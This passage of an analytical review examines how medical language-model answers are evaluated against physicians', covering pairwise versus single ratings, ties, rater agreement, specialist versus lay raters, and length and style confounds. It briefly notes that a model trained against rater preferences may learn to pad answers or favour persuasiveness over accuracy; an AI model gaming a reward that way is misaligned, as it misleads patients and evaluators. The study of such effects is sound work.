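1. The model's answer fails on consensus in 8.3% of pairs (100 − 91.7), and the physician's fails in 7.9% (100 − 92.1).
2. At most 16.2% of pairs contain a failing answer. That is the figure if the two never fail on the same question; any overlap makes it smaller.
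3. Both answers therefore pass in at least 83.8% of pairs.
4. Raters preferred the model in 72.9% of pairs. Even if every pair with a failing answer were among these, that would leave 56.7% (72.9 − 16.2).

So in at least 56.7% of all pairs, raters preferred the model's answer on agreement with medical consensus although both answers would have passed. Most of the model's lead on this axis must therefore come from differences between acceptable answers, which raters can't record on the single-answer form, rather than from physicians' answers that contradict consensus.

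Singhal and colleagues give an example of such a difference, although it compares Med-PaLM 2 with the older Med-PaLM, not with a physician. The question was "Can incontinence be cured?" Med-PaLM replied in three sentences that the problem is common, that treatments include medication, surgery and behavioural changes, and that a cure depends on the cause and severity. Med-PaLM 2 defined the word, listed causes, said many cases can be managed but not cured, suggested bladder training and absorbent pads, and advised seeing a doctor. Nothing in the shorter answer seems to contradict the consensus, but the rater said the longer one reflected it better.

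Single and paired ratings can also rank the two models differently. In single ratings on the 140 questions, 92.9% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with consensus, against 91.7% of Med-PaLM 2's, a difference well within chance. In paired ratings on the larger set, raters preferred Med-PaLM 2 on consensus by 57.3% to 21.5%.

The same arithmetic works for other axes. The middle column of the table below is the sum of the two fault rates from the single ratings, which is the largest possible share of pairs in which at least one answer has the fault. The right-hand column is the share of pairs in which raters named one answer as worse.

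| Axis | Pairs with a fault in either answer, at most | Pairs in which raters named a worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 16.2% | 84.7% |
| Missing content | 24.8% | 70.3% |
| Extent of possible harm | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Inaccurate or irrelevant content | 12.9% | 40.7% |
| Demographic bias | 5.8% | 5.6% |

The strangest result is in the harm row, where raters named a more harmful answer in 48.2% of pairs, although at most 13.8% of pairs should have contained an answer with any possible harm. Two answers rated "no harm", the best rating on the single form, should tie. So in at least a third of all pairs, a rater judged one answer more harmful even though both would have been rated "no harm" on their own. The most likely reason is that raters notice an omission more easily when the other answer includes the missing information. For example, a rater may see no harm in an answer that doesn't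 mention when to see a doctor until they read one that does.

If that is right, pairwise comparison is the more sensitive format, and there are general reasons to expect this. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, a 2020 paper on evaluating chatbots, notes that raters must keep to the same standard across items when they give absolute scores, but not when they choose between two items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judging paintings agreed with one another more when comparing pairs than when giving single scores, for 14 of 15 combinations of category and criterion. The gain was largest for overall quality and smallest for the use of colour, which fits the idea that comparison helps most with fairly vague criteria, such as "reflects consensus better".

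A less comfortable explanation is that a second answer changes what raters look for. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which was not about medicine, annotators scored answers both singly and side by side. The two formats produced different rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of that must be ordinary inconsistency, but the paper attributes it to annotators paying attention to different qualities in each format. A physician who reads one answer may mainly look for mistakes, while a physician who reads two can easily see what one includes and the other lacks. This favours the more thorough answer on every axis where thoroughness could count.

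Both explanations are probably partly true, and the published results can't separate them. Separating them would require the same physicians to rate the same answers in both formats, using a single scale that distinguishes between good answers more finely than pass or fail.

Neither format replaces the other, because comparing pairs shows which answer is better but not whether either is good enough. The reward model's formula has the same limitation. It depends only on the difference between two answers' values of r, so adding 10 to every r would leave every predicted choice unchanged. Excluding ties, raters chose Med-PaLM 2 on consensus 86% of the time, which corresponds to an r about 1.8 higher than the physicians'. That gap would be the same whether both sets of answers were excellent or dangerous.

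Single ratings are also cheaper when there are many sources to compare. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, six senior doctors in Rwanda used an adapted version of the Med-PaLM 2 form to rate 506 answers from local clinicians and five models, for about $9 an answer. With six sources, rating one answer from each takes six ratings per question, while comparing every pair would take fifteen, each with two answers to read.

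### What a tie means

Winning on "eight of nine axes" means only that, among pairs that weren't ties, raters preferred the model's answer more often than the physician's. They preferred the model in more than half of all pairs on five axes: consensus, comprehension, recall, reasoning and omissions. On both harm axes, a tie was the most common verdict. On bias, the model's win rests on about 60 of the 1,058 pairs.

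How researchers treat ties can make the same data look quite different. On extent of harm, the model did better in 41.8% of all pairs, but in 87% of the pairs that weren't ties. Both figures are correct, but either one alone is misleading, so a study should always report how often the model did better, how often the physician did, and how often they tied, as Singhal and colleagues do.

A tie can also mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the rater doesn't know enough to choose. The single ratings suggest that most ties in this study were between acceptable answers, but the tie button doesn't record this. Hosseini and colleagues, who had doctors compare models with one another, offered separate buttons for "equally good" and "equally bad". This is an easy improvement, and the distinction matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether a model is safe to use and to developers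 looking for questions on which it needs more training.

A tie rate of 94.3% on bias might mean that hardly any of the answers were biased, or that raters seldom notice bias when a form has only one question about it. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), raters judged Med-PaLM 2's answers on several specific kinds of bias, such as stereotypes and the omission of social causes of illness. On HealthSearchQA questions, they reported substantially more bias than raters had with the single question. Some of that difference may arise because raters who are asked only about bias also use those questions to mark down answers that are poor in other ways. Still, a tie on a broad question is weak evidence that neither answer was biased.

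### Nine findings or one impression?

If raters form one overall opinion of an answer and repeat it on each axis, which psychologists call a halo effect, the table's eight wins are one win counted eight times. The incontinence example looks like a case of this. The rater marked Med-PaLM's three-sentence answer as worse on eight of the nine axes and tied on bias. The eight included inaccurate or irrelevant content and the extent and likelihood of harm, though it's hard to see anything irrelevant in those three sentences, let alone dangerous.

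Some of the axes also overlap by definition. An answer that mentions more relevant facts will tend to win on both recall and omissions, because the two axes measure nearly the same thing. The results for extent and likelihood of harm are within three points of each other in every column, and raters may well have treated the two harm questions as one.

Hosseini and colleagues reached a similar view when they adapted the Med-PaLM axes for their own study. They merged extent and likelihood of harm into a single axis, then asked three doctors whether any of the remaining criteria were unclear or redundant. The doctors suggested also merging missing content and unnecessary content into an "efficiency" axis, on which a good answer includes the relevant facts and leaves out the rest.

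Merging the harm axes loses little, but merging missing content with inaccurate or irrelevant content into one efficiency axis would have hidden the most informative result in the Med-PaLM 2 table. The model's answers covered more but also contained more inaccurate or irrelevant content. The model won on missing content by 64.0% to 6.3% and lost on inaccurate or irrelevant content by 14.1% to 26.6%. A tally on the merged axis would probably have shown a comfortable win for the model.

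That split is also the best evidence against a pure halo effect, since raters who only repeated an overall opinion would have favoured the model on the ninth axis, inaccurate or irrelevant content, too. Physicians also led on this axis in Med-PaLM 2's single ratings, where it had the largest gap, so the result isn't specific to the pairwise format. The share of ties ranged from 11.2% on recall to 94.3% on bias, which also suggests that raters read the questions.

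The nine axes may reflect about three findings. The model's answers contained more useful material, which would explain most of its lead on recall, omissions, consensus and reasoning. They also contained more material that was wrong or irrelevant. And raters thought they were less likely to do harm, perhaps because raters saw omissions as the main danger. This grouping is a guess from the totals. Checking it would require the nine verdicts for each pair. If the model wins on harm almost only where it also wins on omissions, harm isn't a separate finding.

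### Agreement on rare faults

All of this assumes that another physician would have given similar ratings. When physicians rated answers one at a time in the Med-PaLM 2 study, three of them rated each answer, so Singhal and colleagues could measure agreement. They report "very good" agreement on ten of the twelve axes and "good" agreement on the other two, which concern missing and unnecessary content.

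These labels are less reassuring than they sound. The statistic is Randolph's kappa, which compares the raters' agreement with what they would reach by picking among the options at random, with every option equally likely:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and k is the number of options. For a yes-or-no question, the formula reduces to 2P − 1. The team counts values above 0.8 as very good and values above 0.6 as good.

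Raters reported bias in about 3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers. If two raters each flagged 3% of the answers at random, without reading them, both would say "no bias" 94.1% of the time (0.97²) and both would say "bias" 0.1% of the time (0.03²), so they would agree in 94.2% of cases. Their kappa would be 0.88, well within the "very good" range.

High agreement of this kind mostly shows that physicians find most answers fine. It is weak evidence that they would flag the same bad ones. Agreement was lower on the two axes where raters found the most faults, but the formula would produce that pattern even if they flagged answers at random.

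Singhal and colleagues chose their statistic because others, such as Krippendorff's alpha, estimate chance agreement from how often raters actually use each option. When a fault is very rare, a few disagreements can make alpha low even though the raters agree on nearly everything. No single number works well here. It would be more useful to know how often a second physician also flags an answer that the first has flagged.

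*IatroBench* (2026), a test of how much harm language models do by withholding medical information, shows how much measures of agreement can differ. Two physicians scored the harm from omissions in 100 responses, and most of their scores were close to zero. Their scores were within one point of each other in 98% of cases and identical in 69%. A version of kappa that adjusts for how often each rater used each score was only 0.58.

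Raters can also agree and be wrong. In one case from *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients. Five physicians and five health equity experts rated the answer. Only one person in each group flagged it, so a majority vote in either group would have labeled the answer unbiased.

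Singhal and colleagues report no measure of agreement for the pairwise comparisons, which carry the study's headline result. They write in the preprint that comparing answers directly "intuitively reduces inter-rater variability", but they did not check this, which they list among the study's limitations. They report 1,066 paired ratings for 1,066 questions, so apparently only one physician judged each pair. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found near-perfect agreement on which answer was better, but the physicians' answers won almost every time, which makes agreement easy. For bias, the *Toolbox* researchers measured agreement in both formats and found it modest by Randolph's kappa and poor by Krippendorff's alpha.

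The missing measure affects what 72.9% means. Perhaps nearly all physicians would prefer the model's answer on about three quarters of the questions. Or physicians might differ in taste, with some choosing the model almost every time and others only half the time. The difference matters to a developer training a reward model on these choices, because in the second case the reward model would learn the average taste of the physicians in the pool. The published confidence interval, 70.2% to 75.5%, doesn't help, since it reflects the choice of questions and not the choice of raters. If the 15 physicians shared the work evenly, each judged about 70 pairs, and two or three with unusual habits could move the total by several points, though they could hardly have produced a lead of six to one.

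## Choosing the raters: generalists, specialists and lay people

Whether a model's answers are rated above physicians' can depend on who rates them. Clinicians judged that Med-PaLM's answers to 140 consumer questions agreed with medical consensus about as often as clinicians' answers did, but lay people rated the clinicians' answers more helpful. In a later pilot with hospital questions, specialist raters tended to prefer Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of generalist physicians, while generalist raters were about evenly split.

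Generalists, specialists and lay people may disagree because they know different things, or because researchers asked them different questions. Most studies vary both at once, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### What each kind of rater can observe

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a study of how lay people judge medical advice, includes two answers to a question from HealthTap, an online service where registered doctors answer patients' questions. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to.

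A lay reader can see that the two answers conflict but can't tell from the text which is right. A generalist probably knows that this condition isn't the lung disease also called emphysema, and would suspect that GPT-3 had confused the two. A chest surgeon would also know whether there are exceptions to the doctor's "no".

Lay raters can say better than physicians whether they understood an answer, whether it addressed their concern, and what they would do next. A physician who finds every answer easy to follow would have trouble predicting which ones lay people understand better. When Shekar and colleagues asked lay people to rate how well they understood each answer from 1 to 5, doctors' answers averaged 3.97 and GPT-3's about 4.5.

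Most lay raters in these studies aren't patients. They imagine having asked the question, so they can't check an answer against their own symptoms or history, and a wrong answer wouldn't harm them.

### Twenty questions from hospital specialists

The pilot is the part of the Med-PaLM 2 work in which specialists and generalists judged the same answers using the same rating question. The material came from a service that Stanford Medicine ran in 2017 and 2018. Specialists sent in questions from treating patients, and a team analysed anonymised patient records and replied with a report.

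Singhal and colleagues began with 100 of these questions and removed those that depended on information only Stanford had, such as how often its doctors order a particular test. Three clinicians without access to Med-PaLM 2 chose 20 of the remaining 66. For each of the 20, a specialist in the asking doctor's field and a generalist each wrote a new answer. Both could use any reference and had no time limit.

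Med-PaLM 2 could search the web, using a procedure that the team calls "chain of retrieval":

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims.
3. It writes search queries to check those claims.
4. Google Search returns studies and websites.
5. The model summarises each document.
6. It writes a final answer from the question and the summaries.

The team kept the first draft out of the last step, because the model otherwise tended to stick to it.

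For each question, one specialist and eleven generalists ranked the three answers from most to least useful, without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist again came from the same field as the doctor who had asked the question. None of the raters had written answers.

| Comparison | Specialist raters | Generalist raters |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer against generalist's | Preferred the model's 65% of the time | About even |
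| Model's answer against specialist's | Preferred the specialist's about 60% of the time | Preferred the specialist's about 60% of the time |

This result led Singhal and colleagues to call for highly specialised raters. Specialists may well have been better judges of questions like these, because the form asked which response was most useful "as an answer to your original question". A generalist therefore had to imagine being, say, an eye surgeon who needed help.

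The difference would affect training. Under the reward model's formula, a 65% preference corresponds to an r about 0.6 higher for the model's answer than for the generalist's. A reward model trained on the generalists' choices would give the two answers about the same r. Training against it would not push a language model toward either kind of answer, even if specialists could see that one was better.

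### How much twenty judgements can show

Because only one specialist judged each question, 65% means 13 questions out of 20. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%, which includes an even split. Twenty coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. The specialists' 60% preference for other specialists' answers is 12 out of 20, which is even weaker evidence of a preference.

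If specialists truly preferred the model's answers to generalists' answers 65% of the time, a study would need about 85 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Even all 66 suitable questions from the Stanford service would have been too few.

The generalists made 220 judgements about only 20 sets of answers. If the judgements were independent, a 60% preference would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if generalists mostly agree about which answer to a question is better, asking eleven of them instead of one adds little, and the margin is closer to 21 points. The true margin lies somewhere in between, and Singhal and colleagues did not measure how much raters' rankings varied.

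The pilot therefore doesn't establish that specialists and generalists disagree, since the specialists' interval includes the even split that generalists gave. It does give some reason to think specialists still wrote better answers than the model, because both groups leaned toward the specialists' answers.

The way researchers combine votes can change the result too. On average across all their votes, generalists rated the model's answers about the same as other generalists' answers. When Singhal and colleagues took the most common ranking for each question, the model came out ahead of the generalists. Counting by question treats a 6–5 win the same as an 11–0 win. A model could win 12 of 20 questions by 6 votes to 5 and lose the other eight by 8 votes to 3, winning 60% of the questions with only 44% of the votes.

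### Which answers could harm a patient

In a separate question on the form, the same raters also judged whether any part of each answer was "so incorrect as to cause patient harm".

| Source of the answers | Harmless according to the specialist | Harmless according to more than 80% of generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Generalists | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Specialists | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

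The two columns use different rules, so they don't show that generalists are more cautious. An answer counts as harmless in the specialists' column if one person says so, but in the generalists' column only if at least nine of the eleven do. Under a simple majority rule, the generalists would have rated all three sources' answers harmless.

In the generalists' column, specialists have the most doubtful answers, even though generalists also found specialists' answers the most useful. Perhaps specialists recommended treatments that some generalists didn't recognise and couldn't easily tell from dangerous ones. The difference could also be chance, since specialists had five doubtful answers and the others had three or four.

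Singhal and colleagues write in their abstract that both groups rated the model's answers to be as safe as physicians', but twenty answers are too few to show that. The specialists saw possible harm in three of the model's answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, and in one of the generalists' answers, which is compatible with a rate from nearly zero to 25%. The model could therefore be several times as dangerous as a generalist, or it could be safer.

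The pilot relied on raters' opinions, although the Stanford team's original reports could have provided an outside check, at least on questions where patient records gave a clear answer.

### Lay ratings of Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

For the first Med-PaLM study, Singhal and colleagues recruited five people in India without a medical background to rate the same answers to 140 questions that the clinicians rated. Each answer went to one lay rater, who judged how well it addressed the intent of the question and how helpful it was, for example in reaching a conclusion or clarifying the next step.

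| Lay raters' judgement | Clinicians' answers | Med-PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 91.1% | 80.3% | 60.6% |
| Somewhat helpful | 7.0% | 16.1% | 26.4% |
| Not helpful | 2.0% | 3.6% | 13.0% |
| Addresses the question's intent | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

The clinicians' lead of about 11 points over Med-PaLM in helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. But there were only five raters, and one with unusual standards could have affected it. The difference between clinicians and Med-PaLM in addressing the question's intent is negligible.

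Lay people don't always prefer the longer answer. The median Med-PaLM answer was about two-thirds longer than the median physician answer, but lay raters found the physicians' answers more helpful.

One pair of answers suggests why. Asked whether stress causes nosebleeds, a physician replied in two sentences that it can, often by raising blood pressure. Singhal and colleagues list this reply among the physicians' answers that raters considered incomplete. Med-PaLM's answer was several times as long and made the same point about blood clotting twice. Someone with a nosebleed might well prefer the physician's answer, but this is only a guess, because how lay raters judged this pair isn't published.

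For Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues used a pool of six lay raters, also in India. The raters found 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers "extremely helpful", compared with 17.1% of Med-PaLM's, and judged that 89.3% directly addressed the question's intent, compared with 73.6%. The published table compares only the two models, so it doesn't show whether lay people preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to physicians'.

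The earlier study's 80.3% is the share of Med-PaLM answers that lay people rated "helpful", while the later 17.1% counts only those rated "extremely helpful", the top of the scale. The team reused its old ratings for Med-PaLM, so apparently most of the answers that lay people called helpful were not rated "extremely helpful".

Med-PaLM 2's 64.3% can't fairly be compared with the clinicians' 91.1%, because it counts only the answers that lay people rated "extremely helpful". Comparing the two would wrongly make Med-PaLM 2 look far worse than the clinicians, and perhaps even worse than Med-PaLM. A fair comparison would need the share of clinicians' answers that received the same rating. The team probably had that figure, since it had collected the ratings for the first study, but the tables don't include it.

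### Specialists and patients judging the same consultation

The AMIE studies are a better place to compare the groups, because physicians and the people playing patients judged the same consultations. In the text-chat study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, specialist physicians rated AMIE significantly better than primary care physicians on 28 of 32 axes. Patient actors rated it significantly better on 24 of 26. (These are the counts in the 2024 preprint.)

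The actors took part in the conversation and rated it as soon as it ended, so they could say whether they had felt listened to. The specialists assessed how AMIE and the physicians had conducted the conversation, as well as the diagnoses and treatment plans each had written afterwards. The two groups had different evidence and answered partly different questions, but they reached the same verdict. Evidently, raters with different levels of medical knowledge don't always have different preferences.

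The actors' ratings showed no significant difference in respect for privacy or in acknowledging mistakes. Only 41 ratings could be compared for mistakes, far fewer than for privacy. An actor can rate how someone acknowledges a mistake only after noticing one, and a patient who doesn't know the right diagnosis will miss many.

The groups partly disagreed in the later video study. The actors preferred the human physicians for rapport, which they could judge directly as participants in the conversation, but the physician raters did not rate the human physicians higher for clinical skill.

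*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested a version of AMIE that could also interpret images and documents, using a design that avoids the bedside pilot's main weakness. Twenty actors played patients in 105 scenarios, once with AMIE and once with one of 19 primary care physicians. Three specialists then judged each of the 210 consultations, with dermatologists rating the skin cases and cardiologists the heart cases. Having three specialists per case lets researchers measure how often specialists agree, which they need to know to tell a specialist's knowledge from a personal preference.

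Real patients may judge differently from actors, who follow a script. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE in a primary care clinic, where clinicians and patients rated its conversations. On each criterion, clinicians rated at most three of the 98 cases borderline. Patients' ratings were also mostly favourable.

On four criteria, more than 20% of patients chose an option meaning that they couldn't rate AMIE, that the criterion didn't apply or that AMIE hadn't done it. The criteria were whether AMIE involved the patient in treatment decisions, whether it provided an appropriate treatment plan, whether the patient was confident in the care, and whether the patient would come back. The researchers explain that these criteria suited the setting less well, so the patients' choices don't simply reflect a lack of knowledge. The form should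 include such an option because without it, those patients would have had to give a rating anyway, and nobody could have told the guesses from the observations.

### Lay trust in inaccurate answers

The most direct evidence on what lay people miss comes from Shekar and colleagues. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then rated whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). From these ratings, the team classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

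The team then selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In one experiment, 98 lay people each read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In another experiment, 96 lay people judged the quality of ten answers each, without knowing the source.

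| Lay judgement | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

High-accuracy GPT-3 answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. Low-accuracy ones scored about the same as doctors', with no significant difference. People were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three kinds of answer. Length can't explain the higher scores, because each kind averaged between 40 and 47 words.

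It is possible to work out how much a lay judgement of validity says about accuracy. Suppose, as in the full set, that 56% of answers are accurate, and that lay people call 95% of accurate answers and 87% of inaccurate ones valid. Then:

1. Answers that are accurate and that lay people call valid make up 53.2% of the total (0.56 × 0.95).
2. Answers that are inaccurate and that lay people call valid make up 38.3% (0.44 × 0.87).
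3. So an answer that a lay reader calls valid has a 58% chance of being accurate (53.2 / 91.5).

Before a lay reader judges an answer, it has a 56% chance of being accurate. The lay reader's approval barely changes that chance. Disapproval is rarer but more informative, since an answer that a lay reader calls invalid has only about a 33% chance of being accurate.

This is a problem for training a medical model on the preferences of ordinary users. Suppose a lay rater compares an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, chooses whichever seems valid, and picks at random when both or neither do. At these rates, and if the two judgements are independent, the rater would choose the accurate answer about 54% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices would learn a little about accuracy, but it could easily learn much more about whatever else makes an answer persuasive.

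The comparison with doctors is less troubling than the paper's title suggests. Shekar and colleagues sorted GPT-3's answers by accuracy but not the doctors', so in the high-accuracy group, GPT-3's better answers were compared with doctors' ordinary ones. Some of the doctors' answers were also carelessly typed. One on taping fingers for American football warned of trouble when "circulaiton is compromised".

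An answer could also be labelled "low accuracy" without any physician calling it wrong, since one "yes" and three "maybe" ratings were enough. More seriously, the physicians who set the labels knew they were judging an AI. When six other physicians rated GPT-3's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been better than their label, so the lay people who called them valid may have been partly right.

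The participants were mostly between 18 and 49, and GPT-3 is very old by 2026 standards. Newer models make fewer errors. But lay readers struggle to spot errors because they don't know the medicine, and better-written answers are unlikely to make errors easier to spot.

### Different questions or different knowledge?

Much of the apparent disagreement between clinicians and lay people over Med-PaLM probably arose because they were asked different questions. Clinicians rated the answers on twelve axes, none of which covered helpfulness, while lay people rated them on two, neither of which covered correctness. The two groups' ratings therefore couldn't have contradicted each other.

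The two groups' verdicts also look closer if one compares lay ratings of helpfulness with other axes on the clinicians' form. Clinicians reported far more inappropriate or incorrect content, and slightly more omissions, in Med-PaLM's answers than in clinicians' answers. On those axes they favored the clinicians' answers, as lay raters did on helpfulness. Lay raters may have reacted to some of the same irrelevant material, though they had no way to report it.

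*Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management* also gave doctors and children's relatives different versions of a questionnaire. Doctors scored every model significantly higher for accuracy than for any other quality, while relatives' scores did not differ significantly between qualities for any model. Doctors may have distinguished accuracy from completeness and practicality, while relatives scored every quality from one general impression. But the pattern could also be due to the different wording, or to having too few relatives to detect a difference.

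Testing the role of knowledge requires asking both groups of raters the same question. The bedside pilot did this, and its result suggests that knowledge matters, because specialists saw an advantage for the model over generalists and generalists did not. However, the evidence rests on 13 specialist judgements against seven. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians and lay raters nearly the same question ("Is this valid?" and "Is this accurate?"). The lay raters accepted most of the answers that physicians had doubted, but the physicians knew the source of the answers and the lay raters did not.

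Differences within the medical profession also support the knowledge explanation. In the drug information study described earlier, the expert and advanced evaluators used the same form, but the expert reported factual errors in far more of ChatGPT's answers.

Raters' medical knowledge probably matters most when they judge correctness, and much less when they judge clarity or manner. AMIE's raters could agree because much of what they judged was visible to both groups. A cleaner test would give specialists, generalists and lay people the same questions and answers, without labels. It would also need a reliable standard of correctness to show which group was right when they disagreed.

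### More raters or more expert ones

Specialists are scarce and expensive, so researchers may hope to replace one specialist with several generalists or with a crowd of lay people. Whether this works depends on why the cheaper raters make mistakes.

Suppose a generalist picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, and generalists make mistakes independently of one another. Then the majority of eleven will be right about 75% of the time. Voting helps here because one person's lapse of attention or odd preference rarely coincides with another's.

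Voting doesn't help when all the raters lack the same fact. If an answer recommends a drug that specialists abandoned last year, eleven generalists who don't know this will all approve it, and their agreement will make the answer look safer than one approval would. The problem is worse with lay raters. If 87% of lay people call a particular wrong answer valid, a majority of eleven will almost certainly make the same mistake.

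Researchers can reduce the cost by asking each group only about what it can observe. Lay people can judge whether an answer is clear and whether they would know what to do next. Generalists can check most routine advice, and specialists can concentrate on the answers where a mistake would be hard for anyone else to see. Those answers are hard to find, because a generalist who doesn't recognise a mistake won't know to pass the answer on. A study or training programme that relies on generalists to refer doubtful answers should therefore also send specialists a random sample of the answers generalists approved.

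## Separating quality from length, style and the name on the answer

Raters can easily see that one answer is longer, tidier or kinder than another, whatever they know about medicine. They can prefer an answer for any of these reasons, or because of who they believe wrote it, even when it is no better medically.

In the Med-PaLM 2 study, the model's median answer length was 794 characters, about 2.35 times the physicians' median of 337.5. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model in both single ratings and pairwise comparisons.

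### What a longer answer gains and loses

Longer answers have an advantage on some axes and a disadvantage on another. An extra sentence can add a relevant fact without removing any, so longer answers tend to do well on recall and omissions. Med-PaLM 2 led the physicians by wide margins on both. But an extra sentence can also be wrong or off topic, so length hurts on inaccurate or irrelevant content, the only axis the physicians won.

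A rough calculation shows how much of that loss could be due to length. In the single ratings, 2.9% of physicians' answers contained inaccurate or irrelevant content. At the same rate per character, 6.7% of answers 2.35 times as long, like Med-PaLM 2's, would contain such content (1 − 0.971^2.35). Raters found it in 10.0% of the model's answers, so length could explain about half the gap. The same calculation for the older Med-PaLM, whose median answer had 565.5 characters, predicts 4.8%, but raters found 18.7%, so length alone clearly doesn't explain that model's result.

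A better model can also write longer answers without making more errors. Med-PaLM 2's answers were about 40% longer than Med-PaLM's. When raters compared the two directly, they judged that Med-PaLM 2's answer had more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 18.4% of pairs and Med-PaLM's in 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When length is part of quality

Some of the higher ratings that longer answers get are deserved. For example, ChatGPT told a person with bleach in their eye to rinse it for at least 15 minutes. The person needed that advice, and it took only a few extra words.

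Readers can also judge length directly. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal. Physicians' answers averaged 2.4, which is too short, and GPT-4o's averaged 3.4, which is slightly too long. On harder questions, the physicians' answers came closer to the ideal length and scored higher for completeness and empathy.

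In other cases, a good reply is short because the writer needs more information. Singhal and colleagues note that whether symptoms are worrying depends on a person's medical history, so asking for it may be better than listing every possible cause. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, while chatbots usually listed possible explanations and sometimes added a question. A rater who sees only these first replies may well mark the physician down for omissions. The chatbots' replies were also harder to read, which could offset some of the benefit of their extra detail.

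Length confounds ratings when raters treat it as a sign of knowledge or effort, but it is part of quality when the extra words contain something the reader needs. Whether to correct for it depends on the purpose of the study. A clinic choosing which of two texts to send to patients has no reason to penalise useful detail. But a researcher needs to correct for length to find out whether the model understands medicine better than physicians do, because the physicians may have known much more than they wrote.

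If raters usually choose the longer answer, a reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone. Developers who then train a language model against that reward model may teach it to pad its answers, even if the raters wanted only the extra information in the longer answers.

### Tone and layout

Models and clinicians also differ in style. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared answers from three language models with therapists' answers. The models' answers were longer, contained more hedges (words such as "may" and "perhaps") and had a slightly more positive tone. Therapists wrote in the first person more often.

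*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the diabetes study described earlier, breaks down the GPT-5.1 system's lead over the specialists by axis. The lead was largest for empathy, at 1.06 points on a five-point scale, and for actionability (how clear and feasible the next steps were), at 0.99. It was about half as large for clinical accuracy (0.56) and guideline adherence (0.50). The warmth and clear layout of the system's answers may also have raised their accuracy scores (a halo effect), but the same pattern would appear if the answers really were somewhat more accurate and much warmer.

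Raters differ in the style they prefer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators agreed on the quality of language less than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.16). The advanced evaluator gave both the physicians' and ChatGPT's answers a median of 5 out of 5, while the expert gave the physicians' answers a median of 4 and ChatGPT's a 3. A correction for style that assumes all raters have the same taste would be wrong for at least one of these evaluators.

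### Comparing answers of similar length

The simplest correction is to recalculate the win rate using only pairs of answers with similar lengths. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this for medically trained versions of several open language models, keeping pairs whose lengths were within 20% of each other. The judge in the table below was also a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which compared each trained version's answers with those of the model it was built from.

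| Model | Trained version's win rate, all questions | Trained version's win rate, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.3% | 74.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 75.3% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 59.0% | 45.5% |

Accounting for length made little difference to the results for Apertus-70B and Gemma. It removed more than half of Apertus-8B's lead over an even split, and the trained version of EuroLLM went from winning to losing.

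Matching answers by length discards a lot of data. In four of the *MeditronFO* comparisons, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 questions and about 40 with six, so a result from six questions is almost useless.

The problem is worse when physicians write the other answers. In the 2023 forum study, three quarters of the physicians' replies had at most 62 words, and three quarters of ChatGPT's had at least 168. Matching by length would leave few pairs, and those would be unusual because the physician had made an exceptional effort or ChatGPT had been exceptionally brief. Evaluators still preferred ChatGPT 62.0% of the time when compared with the longest quarter of physicians' replies, but most of those replies were probably much shorter than ChatGPT's, so this isn't a matched comparison.

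Researchers can instead ask for answers of a particular length, but most of the diabetes specialists ignored the suggested length. The system still outscored the one specialist whose answers were nearly as long. This is some evidence that length doesn't fully explain the system's higher scores, though it comes from one person's 24 answers.

### Rewriting the answers

To isolate style, researchers can rewrite the physicians' answers to look like the model's:

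1. An editor gives each physician's answer the model's layout, tone and sentence structure, without changing the medical content.
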